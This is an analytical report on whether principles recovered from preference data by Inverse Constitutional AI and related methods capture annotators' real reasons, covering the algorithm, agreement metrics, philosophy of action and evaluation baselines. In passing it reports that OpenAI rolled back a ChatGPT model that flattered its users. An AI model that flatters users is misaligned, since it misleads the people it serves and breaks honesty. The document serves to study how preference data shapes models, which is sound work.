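# Do principles recovered from preference data capture annotators' actual reasons?

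## How principles are recovered from preference data

A preference dataset is a large collection of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses to it (usually written by language models) and a record of which response a person, called the annotator, chose. AI developers train chatbots on this data, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, they train a second model to predict annotators' choices, then train the chatbot to write responses that this model scores highly. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, rank models using the same kind of data.

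*Inverse Constitutional AI*, the GitHub user rdnfn's public code for the method of that name, includes an example in which the prompt asks for a short story about a pet. In response A, a black cat prowls the rooftops of a city at night and discovers a hidden garden. In response B, a golden retriever finds a worn toy in the park and carries it home. The annotator chose A. The example lists two rules that could explain the choice. One selects the response that evokes a sense of mystery, and the other selects the response with the more adventurous setting. A liking for cats or a habit of picking the first response would also lead to A, and the data doesn't record the annotator's reason.

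Written reasons would be useful, above all for auditing, because a model trained on human choices can absorb regularities that nobody intended to teach. For example, OpenAI had to roll back a ChatGPT model that flattered its users, as Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for measuring which traits human feedback rewards. In the Chatbot Arena data they examined, structured formatting and length were the traits most strongly associated with being chosen. Written principles can also be used to label new data and personalise chatbots. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024; presented at ICLR 2025) drew principles from 100 labelled pairs and had a language model use them to label 1,000 new pairs. They also wrote separate lists of principles for two Chatbot Arena users, from nine choices by one and twelve by the other,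 as a first step towards chatbots that adapt to one person's taste in a form that person can read and edit.

### The problem as an optimisation

The name plays on Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. There, people write a list of principles, a "constitution", and a language model judges responses by it, which replaces part of the human feedback. Findeis and colleagues run this backwards. They start from the judgements and look for the list:

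$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\ \mathrm{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c| \le n\ \}$$

Here *c* is a candidate set of principles, *p<sub>o</sub>* is the original choices, and *p<sub>M</sub>(c)* is the choices a language model *M* makes on the same pairs when its instructions contain *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which *p<sub>o</sub>* and *p<sub>M</sub>(c)* match. The limit *n* keeps the list short enough to read; Findeis and colleagues mostly set it to five, and to three for the individual users. They describe the task as lossy compression, since a few sentences cannot hold everything that went into dozens or hundreds of decisions.

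The quantity to be maximised depends on the model *M*, so the best list of principles is only the best for that model. Agreement compares the model's choices with the annotator's, so a principle the annotator had in mind scores the same as one that happens to pick out the same responses.

Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT thesis titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, independently chose the same name and much the same aim as Findeis and colleagues. He first grouped the preference pairs, then had a language model write principles for each group. The groups reflected the topics of the conversations rather than what people preferred in them, and he concluded that the approach had failed to extract a set of principles from the data. Findeis and colleagues generate the principles first and do the grouping afterwards.

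### Five steps

The algorithm first uses a language model, called the proposer model, to suggest principles. The model receives a single pair of responses, marked as chosen and rejected, and generates possible reasons for the annotator's choice. It must write these as rules of ten words or fewer that begin with "Select the response that...". By default, each pair goes through two versions of the prompt. One is neutral, and the other says that the annotator was looking for bad responses and asks for rules that pick out bad traits. Early trials had suggested that a single prompt did not reliably produce both kinds of rules.

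The proposer model guesses the reason for each choice from the two texts and the outcome. It has no information about the annotator or their other choices, so a preference that shows only across many pairs enters the list only if it also looks like a plausible explanation of one of them. Findeis and colleagues tried showing the model five pairs at once, which raised agreement on two of their four test datasets and lowered it on the other two. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026), a later variant, replaces the single guess with a debate in which several personas, all played by language models, offer competing rationales for each comparison. The principles are then drawn from these rationales.

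Since the proposer model works pair by pair, it produces many near-duplicates. In the second step, an embedding model turns each principle into a string of numbers, with similar numbers for similar sentences, and a standard clustering algorithm (k-means) uses these numbers to divide the principles into groups. In the third step, the algorithm keeps one principle from each group at random. "More polite" and "more respectful" could easily land in the same group, and then which of the two appears in the finished list would be a matter of chance.

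To test the principles, a language model in a different role, the reader model, receives a batch of them and a pair of responses, without being told which response won. For each principle, it votes for the first response, the second, or "not applicable". The model is instructed not to declare ties and to vote even when it is unsure. The votes are not guaranteed to be stable, and rdnfn notes that versions of the code from 0.4.2 onwards make about three times as many model calls by default to improve them.

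In the last step, filtering, the algorithm compares the votes with the recorded choices and drops principles that do not help to reproduce those choices. It also drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs, on the assumption that such a specific rule will not generalise. It ranks the remaining principles by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones and keeps the top *n*. This ranking scores each principle separately, whereas the formula's goal is to find the best *set*, so five high-scoring principles may all express a preference for detail. An optional extra round of clustering reduces this repetition.

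To evaluate the finished list, Findeis and colleagues give a language model, called the judge, all the principles and a pair of responses. They tell it to pick one response by following the principles where they apply and to choose at random where they do not. This evaluation does not use the votes from the testing step, so the procedure that scores the whole list differs from the one that selects individual principles.

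### Coverage, accuracy and reconstruction agreement

An invented dataset of six pairs is enough to show the three measures the literature relies on. The two principles are "select the more polite response" and "select the shorter response". A dash means that the principle did not apply, according to the reader model.

| Pair | Recorded choice | Vote: more polite | Vote: shorter | Verdict, politeness first | Verdict, brevity first |
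|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | – | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | – | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | A |
| 5 | A | B | A | B | A |
| 6 | B | B | A | B | A |

Coverage is the share of pairs to which a principle applies. Politeness applies to four of the six pairs (67%) and brevity to all six (100%). Accuracy is how often a principle favours the chosen response when it applies. Politeness does so on three of its four pairs (75%) and brevity on four of its six (67%). Both figures are needed to judge a principle, because one with perfect accuracy may apply to only two pairs, and one with full coverage may be no more accurate than chance.

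The filter's ranking combines coverage and accuracy. For *N* pairs, correct minus incorrect votes equals *N* × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1), which gives both principles a score of 2 here. On a larger dataset, the same formula can rank a broad principle above a much more accurate one. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs. A principle that applies to 900 of them and is right 55% of the time scores 495 − 405 = 90. A principle that applies to 120 and is right 85% of the time scores 102 − 18 = 84, so it ranks lower. The filter also drops any consideration that arises in only one pair in twenty, because its coverage is below the 10% cut-off, even if it always decides the annotator's choice in those pairs. For example, if dangerous medical advice is rare in the dataset, the principles would not show that an annotator rejects every response containing it.

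Reconstruction agreement is the share of pairs on which the verdict reached with the whole set of principles matches the recorded choice. The two principles conflict in pairs 4, 5 and 6, so the score depends on which one takes precedence, even though their wording and the votes stay the same. If politeness takes precedence, and brevity decides only where politeness does not apply, the verdicts match the record on five of the six pairs (83%). If brevity takes precedence, they match on four (67%).

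### Three roles

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, build their whole analysis on that gap. A list of principles, they argue, is "not yet an executable decision rule", because it leaves open which principle prevails in a conflict and what to do when none of them quite fits. They therefore split the process into three roles. Their "discoverer" is the proposer model. Their "annotator" is the reader model, an awkward label given that everyone else in the field also uses the word for the people who made the choices. Their "executor" is the combining rule: whatever turns the votes, or the list itself, into one verdict. (What they call a constitution is a principle set, and their "reconstruction accuracy" is reconstruction agreement. Findeis and colleagues say "relevance" for coverage.)

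Some rules for combining principles can be inspected. A majority vote picks the response that more principles favour. A priority order follows the most accurate principle that applies. A decision tree learns from the data a sequence of questions about the votes ("did politeness favour A? if not, did brevity?"), and boosted trees add up many small trees. A judge model instead applies and combines the principles in one step, without showing how. It can weigh the principles sensibly, but it can also use criteria that aren't on the list. Clifford and colleagues found that, with the same principles, a judge model and a majority vote reached different verdicts on about a quarter of the test pairs.

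A principle's coverage and accuracy also depend on which model reads it and under what instructions. Clifford and colleagues tell their reader model to answer "None" only if a rule truly cannot apply, and otherwise to pick the response that fits better. A prompt that allowed "None" more freely would probably lower the coverage of many principles, even with their wording unchanged. The combining rule can also affect which principles are chosen. For their main experiments, Clifford and colleagues built each set by adding, one at a time, whichever principle most improved a majority vote on the training pairs, so the sets are suited to majority voting in particular.

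### From reproduced choices to stated reasons

The recovered principles are easy to read as annotators' reasons because the proposer model was prompted for those reasons, its answers are in ordinary language, and the surviving principles have passed a test against real decisions. For example, Findeis and colleagues recovered "select the response that is concise and to the point" from one demographic group's choices, and it sounds like a report of what those people care about. Kingslin and colleagues start from the complaint that choices conceal the considerations behind them, but the evidence they offer for their variant is that it predicts choices better on average and that language models prefer the lists it produces.

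Findeis and colleagues write that they cannot validate whether the original annotators used the recovered principles, and that quite different sets of principles may fit the data equally well. Their software displays a warning whenever it generates a list. In *Feedback Forensics*, they call a trait "encouraged" by human feedback only in the sense that choices correlate with it, whatever the annotators intended.

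How much this matters depends on how the principles are used. Someone who wants labels for new pairs only needs verdicts that match what the annotators would have chosen, not their reasons. For auditing, Findeis and colleagues argue that a harmful principle that fits the data is worth knowing about even if no annotator followed it, because a model trained on the same data may learn it anyway. That seems right. But claims about what a person or group values need more than a good fit to the data, and they also warn that a malicious user could pick, from several explanations that fit, the one that suits a prejudice. Such claims assume that principles that reproduce the choices also state the reasons for them, which the algorithm does not test.

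## What it means for a principle to be an annotator's reason

Suppose an annotator picks longer answers because they look thorough to her, and an algorithm recovers the principle "select the longer response" from her choices. Someone could make four different claims about that principle, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it amounts to for "select the longer response" |
|---|---|
| Prediction | A language model that applies the principle picks the responses she picked. |
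| Pattern | Her choices really do go with length. A word count would confirm it, and the tendency continues in pairs the algorithm has not seen. |
| Cause | Length made a difference. If the chosen responses had been shorter and otherwise the same, she would have chosen them less often. |
| Reason | She chose the responses for being longer. In her eyes, length counted in their favour. |

The prediction claim is about a principle and a language model together. It can be true even if the principle has no effect on which responses the judge model picks, because the model may pick the same responses as the annotator without it. The pattern claim is only about the annotator's choices, so when the principle is about length, one can check the claim without a language model.

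Both claims are true of this annotator. The cause claim is also true if she judges thoroughness by appearance, because padding a short answer with filler would make it look more thorough to her. Padding would not sway an annotator who instead counts the points each answer covers. The two annotators could still leave identical records, because answers that cover more points tend to be longer. Only an experiment that changes length without changing content would distinguish them.

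The reason claim is false for both annotators because neither sees length as a merit. The first might even say she dislikes long answers, although people's accounts of their own reasons are not always reliable.

"Select the more thorough response" states her reason, but it may fit her choices less well than the length principle does. Say she picks the longer response in all of 100 pairs, and the longer response is the more thorough one in 75 of them. The length principle predicts all 100 choices correctly, while the thoroughness principle, applied by a reader model that judges thoroughness perfectly, predicts 75. The filter scores each principle by correct minus incorrect votes, so the length principle gets 100 and the thoroughness principle gets 50, even though thoroughness is her reason. Its score is lower because she sometimes misjudged which response was more thorough, and the filter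 uses the reader model's judgment instead of hers. The four claims usually rise in strength, but mistakes like hers mean that the reason claim can be true when the weaker claims are doubtful.

### Having a reason and acting on it

A central subject of the philosopher Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) is the difference between a plausible explanation of a choice and the actual reason for it. For Davidson, a reason consists of favouring actions of a certain kind and believing that this action is of that kind. For example, an annotator might favour choosing thorough answers and believe that response A is thorough.

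A person can have such a reason and perform the action, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose the annotator also wants to reward accuracy and believes that A is accurate. She then has a good reason to pick A, but on this occasion she picks it because it looks thorough. Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if "the agent performed the action because he had the reason", and he took this "because" to be causal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives his argument that only a causal link can explain why, of the many reasons we have for an action, just one is the reason we did it.

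The proposer model generates principles that could have been the annotator's reasons. Filtering keeps those that could have been her reasons on many occasions, but it does not show whether she acted on them.

A feature of a response, such as its length, can cause an annotator to choose it without being her reason for the choice. On a small screen, a long response might push the other one out of sight, so that she picks the long one because it is the only one she can see.

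Some philosophers deny that reasons are causes. They think that explaining an action means showing why it made sense to the person who did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called the causal view the dominant position in 2002. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that Davidson's argument for the causal view also needs the idea that some reasons move a person more strongly than others. Opponents of the causal view can use that idea too, so the argument may not favour either side. This dispute makes no practical difference for preference data, because both sides accept that the annotator had two reasons and acted on one, and a record of her choice contains neither its cause nor the relative strength of her motives.

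### Formulas that predict judgements

Psychologists ran into this problem when they began to model expert judgement with equations. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, considered judges who rate people from a fixed set of scores. The simplest model of such a judge is a weighted sum,

$$J = A_1X_1 + A_2X_2 + \dots + A_kX_k$$

where *J* is the judgement, each *X* is a piece of information and each *A* is the weight that makes the formula fit best. One of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores. The best weighted sum correlated 0.95 with those ratings, which was higher than the reliability of the ratings themselves (0.88).

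Hoffman argued that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. If a judge's ratings equal the sum of two positive scores, *X* + *Y*, they also equal √(*X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*), so we can't tell from the ratings whether the judge adds the scores or uses a more roundabout method. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so they share a chemical formula, but their crystals have different structures. Similarly, a formula can describe someone's judgements accurately without describing how the person makes them.

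He also had judges divide 100 points among the scores to show how much they thought each one mattered. The formula predicted one judge's ratings almost perfectly, but that judge's points differed noticeably from the formula's weights. A second judge's points were close to the weights, though the formula predicted that judge's ratings less well (0.83). Two judges are only an illustration, but they show that a formula that predicts a judge's ratings better doesn't necessarily match the judge's own account better.

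In another of Hoffman's cases, a psychologist described an elaborate method for rating sociability, in which some scores mattered only when extreme and others only in pairs. Hoffman built a formula with those features, and it correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. By his own argument, however, the plain sum's slightly better fit does not prove that the psychologist was adding up scores.

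A formula can give weight to information the judge never saw. In one worked example, a score gets a weight of −0.57 only because it is correlated with another score, and Hoffman points out that the weight would be the same if the judge had never had access to the first score. He proposed a corrected measure that gives such a score no weight. But this kind of correction works only if the formula also includes the information the judge really used. If a list of candidate principles omits thoroughness, length can stand in for it, and no one could tell from the scores.

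Hoffman thought a model that predicts well is an adequate description for scientific purposes, whether or not it resembles the judge's mental process. In this report's terms, he was content with the prediction and pattern claims.

Later work gave a reason to be careful even about what we infer about a judge from good prediction. Formulas fitted to experts' judgements often predicted real outcomes better than the experts did. One attractive explanation was that the formula captured the expert's policy and removed the inconsistency. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, recounts how he and Bernard Corrigan tested this in 1974. They replaced the fitted weights with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each piece of information should count, and built 10,000 such formulas for each of five datasets.

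In one dataset, people predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois, and their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades. The correlation was 0.50 for formulas fitted to the predictors' judgements, an average of 0.51 for the random formulas, and 0.60 for a formula that gave every piece of information equal weight. Across the five datasets, the random formulas did about as well as the fitted ones, so the fitted formulas' success was not evidence that they had captured what was distinctive about each expert's policy.

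This happens because weighted sums are insensitive to their weights as long as the signs stay the same. If *X* and *Y* are standardised and unrelated, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at 0.80. Dawes's figures are for predicting outcomes such as grades, so they do not measure how well random weights would reproduce a judge's own choices. But the insensitivity is mathematical, and it probably affects preference data wherever good qualities occur together. If the more accurate response is usually also clearer and more detailed, it is hard to tell from an annotator's choices which quality they cared about most.

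### Same verdicts, different reasons

Moral philosophers have a general account of how two sets of reasons can lead to the same verdicts. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, separate a moral theory's verdicts about what is permissible from the reasons it gives for them. They represent the reasons by two components. The first, *N*, picks out which properties of the options matter in a given situation. The second, written ⊵, is a weighing relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which others. Together they yield the verdicts:

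$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \trianglerighteq N(y,K) \text{ for all } y \in [K]\}$$

Here *K* is the situation, [*K*] is the set of available options, and *N*(*x*,*K*) is the set of *x*'s properties that matter in *K*. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. A principle set corresponds roughly to *N*, and the combining rule to the weighing relation.

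Different combinations of the two can produce the same *R*. Dietrich and List cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that his preferred versions of three rival moral theories agree in essentially all their recommendations. One bases morality on consequences, one on Kant's ethics and one on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If he is right, these theories approve the same actions but disagree about what makes those actions right.

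Theories that agree in every possible situation are an extreme case, because no further verdict could tell them apart. A preference dataset contains a limited number of pairs, so two annotators who made the same choices on all of them might still disagree about a padded answer. Better-chosen pairs would therefore remove some of the ambiguity in real data.

Dietrich and List also point out that, if any property may count as relevant, any pattern of verdicts can be reproduced by some set of reasons. One could invent the property "being option *x* in situation *K*" and declare that it outweighs the rest. They therefore suggest restricting which properties count. Similarly, the ten-word limit on principles and the 10% coverage cut-off in Inverse Constitutional AI rule out lists that merely restate the data, but many sensible lists remain.

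Does it matter which reasons are correct if the verdicts agree? Dietrich and List compare the question to a dispute about science. Instrumentalists think a theory's main purpose is to fit the observations, so the choice between theories that fit equally well matters little. Realists think at most one of those theories correctly describes what lies behind the observations. Dietrich and List think that anyone who cares about moral reasons should want a theory's reasons represented as well as its verdicts. Their argument concerns moral theories rather than the psychology of annotators, but Hoffman takes a recognisably instrumentalist position on judges.

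### Reasons as the best interpretation

Interpretivists hold that a person's beliefs, desires and reasons are whatever the best overall interpretation of that person assigns. They therefore reject the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that there is a fact about why the annotator chose as she did hidden behind her choice.

David Lewis set out the task in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. General principles constrain the answer. For instance, Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour and be ones that a person with his history could reasonably have. Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) adds an account of what makes such an interpretation true. Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the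 data that is more compact than a full listing, even if the description contains some errors. He took beliefs and desires to be patterns of this kind in what people do. The description of Inverse Constitutional AI as lossy compression closely resembles this account.

If the interpretivists are right, a principle can be an annotator's reason even if no inner event matches its wording. Hoffman's sum and his square root would be two ways of writing the same pattern, and it would be pointless to ask which one the judge "really" used. In favourable cases, a short list of principles could truly state someone's reasons just because it is the best summary of their behaviour.

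But the best summary of a preference dataset is not the best interpretation of a person. Lewis's interpreter has all the facts about Karl, including what happens in his brain. For the annotator, the relevant evidence would include what she says about her choices, the answers she writes herself and her annoyance when someone shows her that a long answer was mostly filler. This evidence favours the interpretation that she wants thoroughness and believes long answers are thorough over the interpretation that she wants length. A list of principles can't represent her mistaken belief, whereas an interpretation can, because it assigns beliefs and desires together.

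Interpretivists also disagree about what to conclude when two interpretations of a person are equally good. Lewis was confident that if two interpretations satisfied every known constraint perfectly and still differed about the person's attitudes, some constraint must be missing. Dennett accepted that two interpretations could differ, each with its own errors, without any deeper fact that made one of them correct. If Dennett is right, some disagreements between rival sets of principles have no correct answer, and it would be a mistake to present either set as the annotators' real reasons.

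### Construct validity

Researchers can make progress without settling this dispute. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl faced a similar difficulty in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955). A psychologist can validate a test for selecting pilots by comparing the scores with how well people later fly, but no single outcome settles whether a test measures a trait such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that psychologists spell out what else should be true if the test measures the trait, and then check those predictions. For example, psychologists can check whether the scores differ between groups that ought to differ, agree with other measures of the trait, and change when the trait should change. They can also study how people go about answering the questions. The case for the test's *construct validity* rests on all these results together and can't be expressed as a single number.

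Reconstruction agreement resembles the pilot test, with the recorded choices as the outcome. "This annotator values thoroughness" is more like a claim about anxiety. It implies that she would prefer a short, complete answer to a long one with gaps once she noticed the gaps, complain about missing points, and show similar preferences when editing text or writing her own. If these predictions failed, the claim about her might be wrong, or the reader model might apply "thoroughness" differently than she does. If they held up, they would support the claim in a way that agreement with the original choices cannot.

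### What each use requires

Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al.) does not claim to have established construct validity. Its ethics statement says that nobody can prove a causal relationship between a set of principles and an annotator's reasoning, and it limits the method to providing information about particular datasets. That leaves the claims about prediction and patterns, which are enough for some of the uses the paper proposes.

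*Bias audits* need the pattern claim. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on three datasets. On Chatbot Arena, it applied to 97% of about 5,100 pairs and favoured the chosen response in 57% of those. Presumably few annotators consider excessive length a virtue. This doesn't matter for an audit, as Findeis and colleagues argue, because a model can learn the pattern whatever the annotators were thinking, and the preference is then hard to find among the model's millions of parameters.

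However, the pattern must exist in the data, and a principle's appearance on a list is weak evidence that it does. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, three of six runs produced principles in favour of verbose or redundant responses. Findeis and colleagues say that such a principle has high support in the dataset. Yet in their larger test, the "overly lengthy" principle was right on only 52% of the AlpacaEval pairs to which it applied, which is consistent with chance. The wording and the models differed between the two experiments, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but an auditor should check a principle's accuracy in this way before reporting a bias. Findeis and colleagues also warn that the method is unlikely to find every harmful pattern, so a list without harmful principles does not show that a dataset is free of harmful patterns.

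An auditor who wants to change how annotators behave needs to know their reasons as well as the pattern in their choices. In the same test, responses with "a definitive stance without nuance" tended to win on Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. Findeis and colleagues note that annotators may have been reacting against chatbots that hedge too much. If so, telling annotators to stop rewarding bluntness would target a preference they don't have. The auditor could still remove or rebalance the affected pairs without knowing the annotators' motives.

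*Extending labels to new pairs* needs only the prediction claim, tested on pairs that played no part in recovering the principles. In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a sample from AlpacaEval and recovered principles from half of it. Using these principles, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels in the other half, compared with 27% for the default judge, which works without these principles. No annotator made the choices in the reversed labels, so the principles predicted the labels without being anyone's reasons. However, the new pairs must resemble the old ones. If the new responses come from a chatbot that pads its answers, the length principle will mislabel pairs for any annotator who counts points, and the developer would then need to know what causes the choices.

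*Personalisation* depends on the prediction claim if the system only picks between existing responses, and on the cause claim if a chatbot writes its own. A chatbot that follows "select the longer response" makes its answers longer, which pleases the user only if length itself matters to them. Findeis and colleagues' two personal lists each improved predictions for the user they came from but transferred poorly to the other user. There were too few choices to hold any back for testing, so even the prediction claim is untested on new choices. Letting users edit the list helps, because a personalised chatbot should follow what its user wants now, whatever the reasons for their earlier choices.

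*Claims about demographic groups* are the broadest. "In this dataset, this group tended to choose shorter responses" describes a pattern, while "People from this region value brevity" is a claim about many individuals' reasons. The pattern alone doesn't support that claim, since a few members with strong tastes could produce the group's average. Findeis and colleagues warn against such readings, but they sometimes use wording that implies them. They studied annotators from one region in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, and wrote that the recovered principles suggest the group prefers the model Mistral-7b "due to" its conciseness.

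The evidence for this was 30 pairs, all selected because someone in the group had chosen Mistral-7b's response. Any trait that usually distinguishes Mistral-7b's answers from those of other models will therefore predict the choices, whether or not anyone cared about it. If Mistral-7b tends to be brief, "select the more concise response" could describe only the model. Even showing that the principle fits a pattern in the group's choices would require pairs in which its members rejected Mistral-7b's response, along with comparable choices by people outside the group.

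## What reconstruction agreement measures

Findeis and colleagues support a recovered principle set mainly with its reconstruction agreement. A figure such as 68% is hard to interpret alone. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) imagine two rules that are each right 55% of the time. That accuracy would be a striking success for a rule that predicts from past returns whether a share price will rise or fall, but a very poor result for one that predicts the Earth's movement from the positions of the Sun and planets.

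To interpret an agreement score, we need to know what score random guessing would get, what score the same language model would get without the principles, and the highest score any rule could get when annotators disagree with one another.

### Chance and the default judge

A coin toss matches half of the recorded choices on average, but it can do noticeably better by luck on a small test set. With 65 pairs, about one coin-tossing judge in twenty scores outside 38% to 62%. With 324 pairs, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%.

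The default judge is usually much harder to beat, because developers train language models on human preferences. When Findeis and colleagues use GPT-4o as the default judge, they also prompt it to give a ranking "from a human perspective", so its task is already to predict what people like.

Their results for two Chatbot Arena users show why this comparison matters. The default judge matched ten of one user's twelve choices (83%). With a list recovered from those choices, GPT-4o matched 93% on average, a gain of about one choice. For the other user, who made nine choices, agreement rose from 89% to 94%, a gain of about half a choice.

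### The ceiling set by disagreement

If annotators disagree about a pair, no rule can match all of them. The documentation of *alpaca eval*, the software that accompanies the AlpacaEval dataset, describes about 650 comparisons from the AlpacaFarm evaluation set, each judged by four people. AlpacaFarm simulates human feedback with language models. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), one person's choices matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, and the simulated annotator matched that majority 65% of the time.

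In one of the experiments below, GPT-4o as a default judge matched 73% of the majority choices on AlpacaEval, so 66% is not the ceiling. A rule can match the majority more often than a typical annotator does because each person's choices include quirks and mistakes, which a rule that always picks the more popular response avoids.

How far the ceiling exceeds a single annotator's agreement rate depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. Suppose that in every pair, each annotator independently has a 74% chance of picking the more popular response. One annotator then matches the majority of three others 66% of the time, as in AlpacaFarm, but a rule that always picks the popular response matches that majority 83% of the time. Now suppose instead that annotators all agree on 32% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. One annotator still matches the majority 66% of the time,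 but no rule can do better on average.

Both cases are invented. Their ceilings stay the same when the label is a majority of four with ties broken at random, which is how Findeis and colleagues set their labels. The real pairs probably fall between the two cases, so the AlpacaEval ceiling is likely between the high 60s and the low 80s, a wide range when the scores under discussion are between 60% and 75%.

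### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues combine a baseline and a ceiling in a measure they call completeness. It divides the improvement a theory makes over a naive rule by the largest improvement possible. For agreement scores, this becomes

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

Suppose a principle set reaches 70% agreement on a dataset with a ceiling of 80%. With chance (50%) as the baseline, its completeness is (70 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 67%. If the baseline is instead the default judge, scoring 65%, completeness falls to (70 − 65)/(80 − 65), or 33%. If the default judge scores 72%, completeness is −25%, because the model did better without the principles.

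Fudenberg and colleagues suggest a naive rule such as random guessing as the baseline, which suits their question of how much predictable behaviour a theory captures. The default judge is a better baseline for measuring what a set of principles contributes, because its verdicts don't require any principles.

Their results show that raw error can be misleading. Cumulative prospect theory, an influential account of how people value gambles, was 95% complete on their data even though its mean squared error was 67.38, which sounds large. The best model they tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

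The ceiling is estimated by looking up how other people responded to exactly the same situation and using the best single prediction, which requires many responses per situation. AlpacaEval has four choices per pair, and many preference datasets have only one, so the ceiling for preference data is usually a rough guess.

### Restrictiveness and a shuffled-label test

A theory can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this by generating hypothetical datasets at random and fitting the theory to each one. For a hypothetical pattern of behaviour *f*, they divide the theory's error by that of a naive rule, then average over many such patterns:

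$$r = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d(\text{theory}, f)}{d(\text{naive rule}, f)}\right]$$

Here *d* is the distance between the pattern and the closest prediction the theory or rule can make. A restrictiveness *r* of 0 means the theory can fit every pattern, while a value near 1 means it usually fits arbitrary data no better than the naive rule.

Cumulative prospect theory is fairly unrestrictive even though it has only three parameters. It fitted the hypothetical data quite well too, so its success on real data is less informative than it looks. A model of how people play unfamiliar games fitted most hypothetical data badly and real data much better. Having few parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that a theory is restrictive. Limiting the number of principles to five doesn't guarantee it either, because the algorithm picks those five from a much larger pool of candidate sentences.

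To apply this idea to principle recovery, one can toss a coin for each training pair to decide which response counts as chosen. One can then run the whole algorithm on these random labels, including the step in which the proposer model suggests principles, measure agreement on the same pairs, and repeat the process many times. If the method averages 60% on random labels, its error is 40%, compared with 50% for chance, so its restrictiveness is 0.8. If it reaches 70% on the real training labels, it could get half of that 20-point advantage over chance from labels with no pattern.

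Neither Findeis and colleagues nor Clifford and colleagues appear to have run this test. It would be most useful where a study has no held-out pairs. For the PRISM group that favoured Mistral-7b, for example, the recovered principles reached 77% agreement, against 58% for the default judge. This is one of the larger gains on real human choices, but the principles were scored on the same 30 pairs that produced them. Principles recovered from 30 preferences chosen by coin toss might also beat the default judge, and without the test we don't know by how much.

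Shuffling labels is uninformative on held-out pairs, because any method averages 50% agreement with random labels. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) argues that held-out data can separate fit from overfitting but can't distinguish a precise theory from a flexible one, because the data still determine which rule is tested. Einsiedler instead scores each theory using parameter values that earlier literature considers plausible. Without fitting, cumulative prospect theory keeps 66% of its completeness, while disappointment aversion, a rival theory, keeps 3%. The equivalent for preference data would be to score principles that someone wrote before seeing any of the choices.

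Coin tosses are only one kind of hypothetical data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang treat the choice of data as a matter of judgement and recommend trying several kinds. The data could also come from a hypothetical annotator with consistent but unusual tastes. Findeis and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels is an extreme example.

### Original and reversed labels on AlpacaEval

In this experiment, GPT-4o recovered principles from 65 AlpacaEval pairs and then used them to judge 65 others. Findeis and colleagues ran it with six random seeds, using both the original majority labels and the same labels reversed for each seed. They later repeated the reversed version with 324 pairs for training and 324 for testing. They also scored a reversed default judge, which always picks the response the default judge rejects.

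| Labels | Test pairs | With recovered principles | Default judge | Reversed default judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 68.46% | 72.56% | 27.95% |
| Reversed | 65 | 66.41% | 26.92% | 72.31% |
| Reversed | 324 | 61.47% | 33.80% | 66.20% (calculated as 100 − 33.80) |

On the original labels, the judge given the principles did slightly worse than the default judge, which had none. The difference is less than three pairs out of 65, so the two effectively matched. Assuming a ceiling of 83%, the principle set is 56% complete relative to chance, but its completeness is negative relative to the default judge.

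Another of their baselines comes close to Einsiedler's idea of scoring a theory without fitting it. They adapted the PopAlign method so that GPT-4o invented principles for each pair, without seeing any human choices, and then picked a response. Its picks matched 69.05% of the original labels. Principles recovered from human choices therefore predicted those choices no better than principles the model invented.

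Findeis and colleagues did not expect a gain here. They wanted to know whether a readable list could match the default judge, and they acknowledge that agreement is a poor test when the model already shares the annotators' preferences. They add that the principles may still give insight into the data in such cases. However, the agreement score is then no evidence that the insight is correct. This limitation is serious because general-purpose human feedback often resembles the preferences that developers have already trained into their models.

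Reversing the default judge's verdicts gave 72% agreement with the reversed labels. The principles raised agreement by 39 points, but only the best of the six runs with principles reached 72%, and the worst scored 54%. On the larger split, even the best run (62.96%) scored lower than reversing the verdicts.

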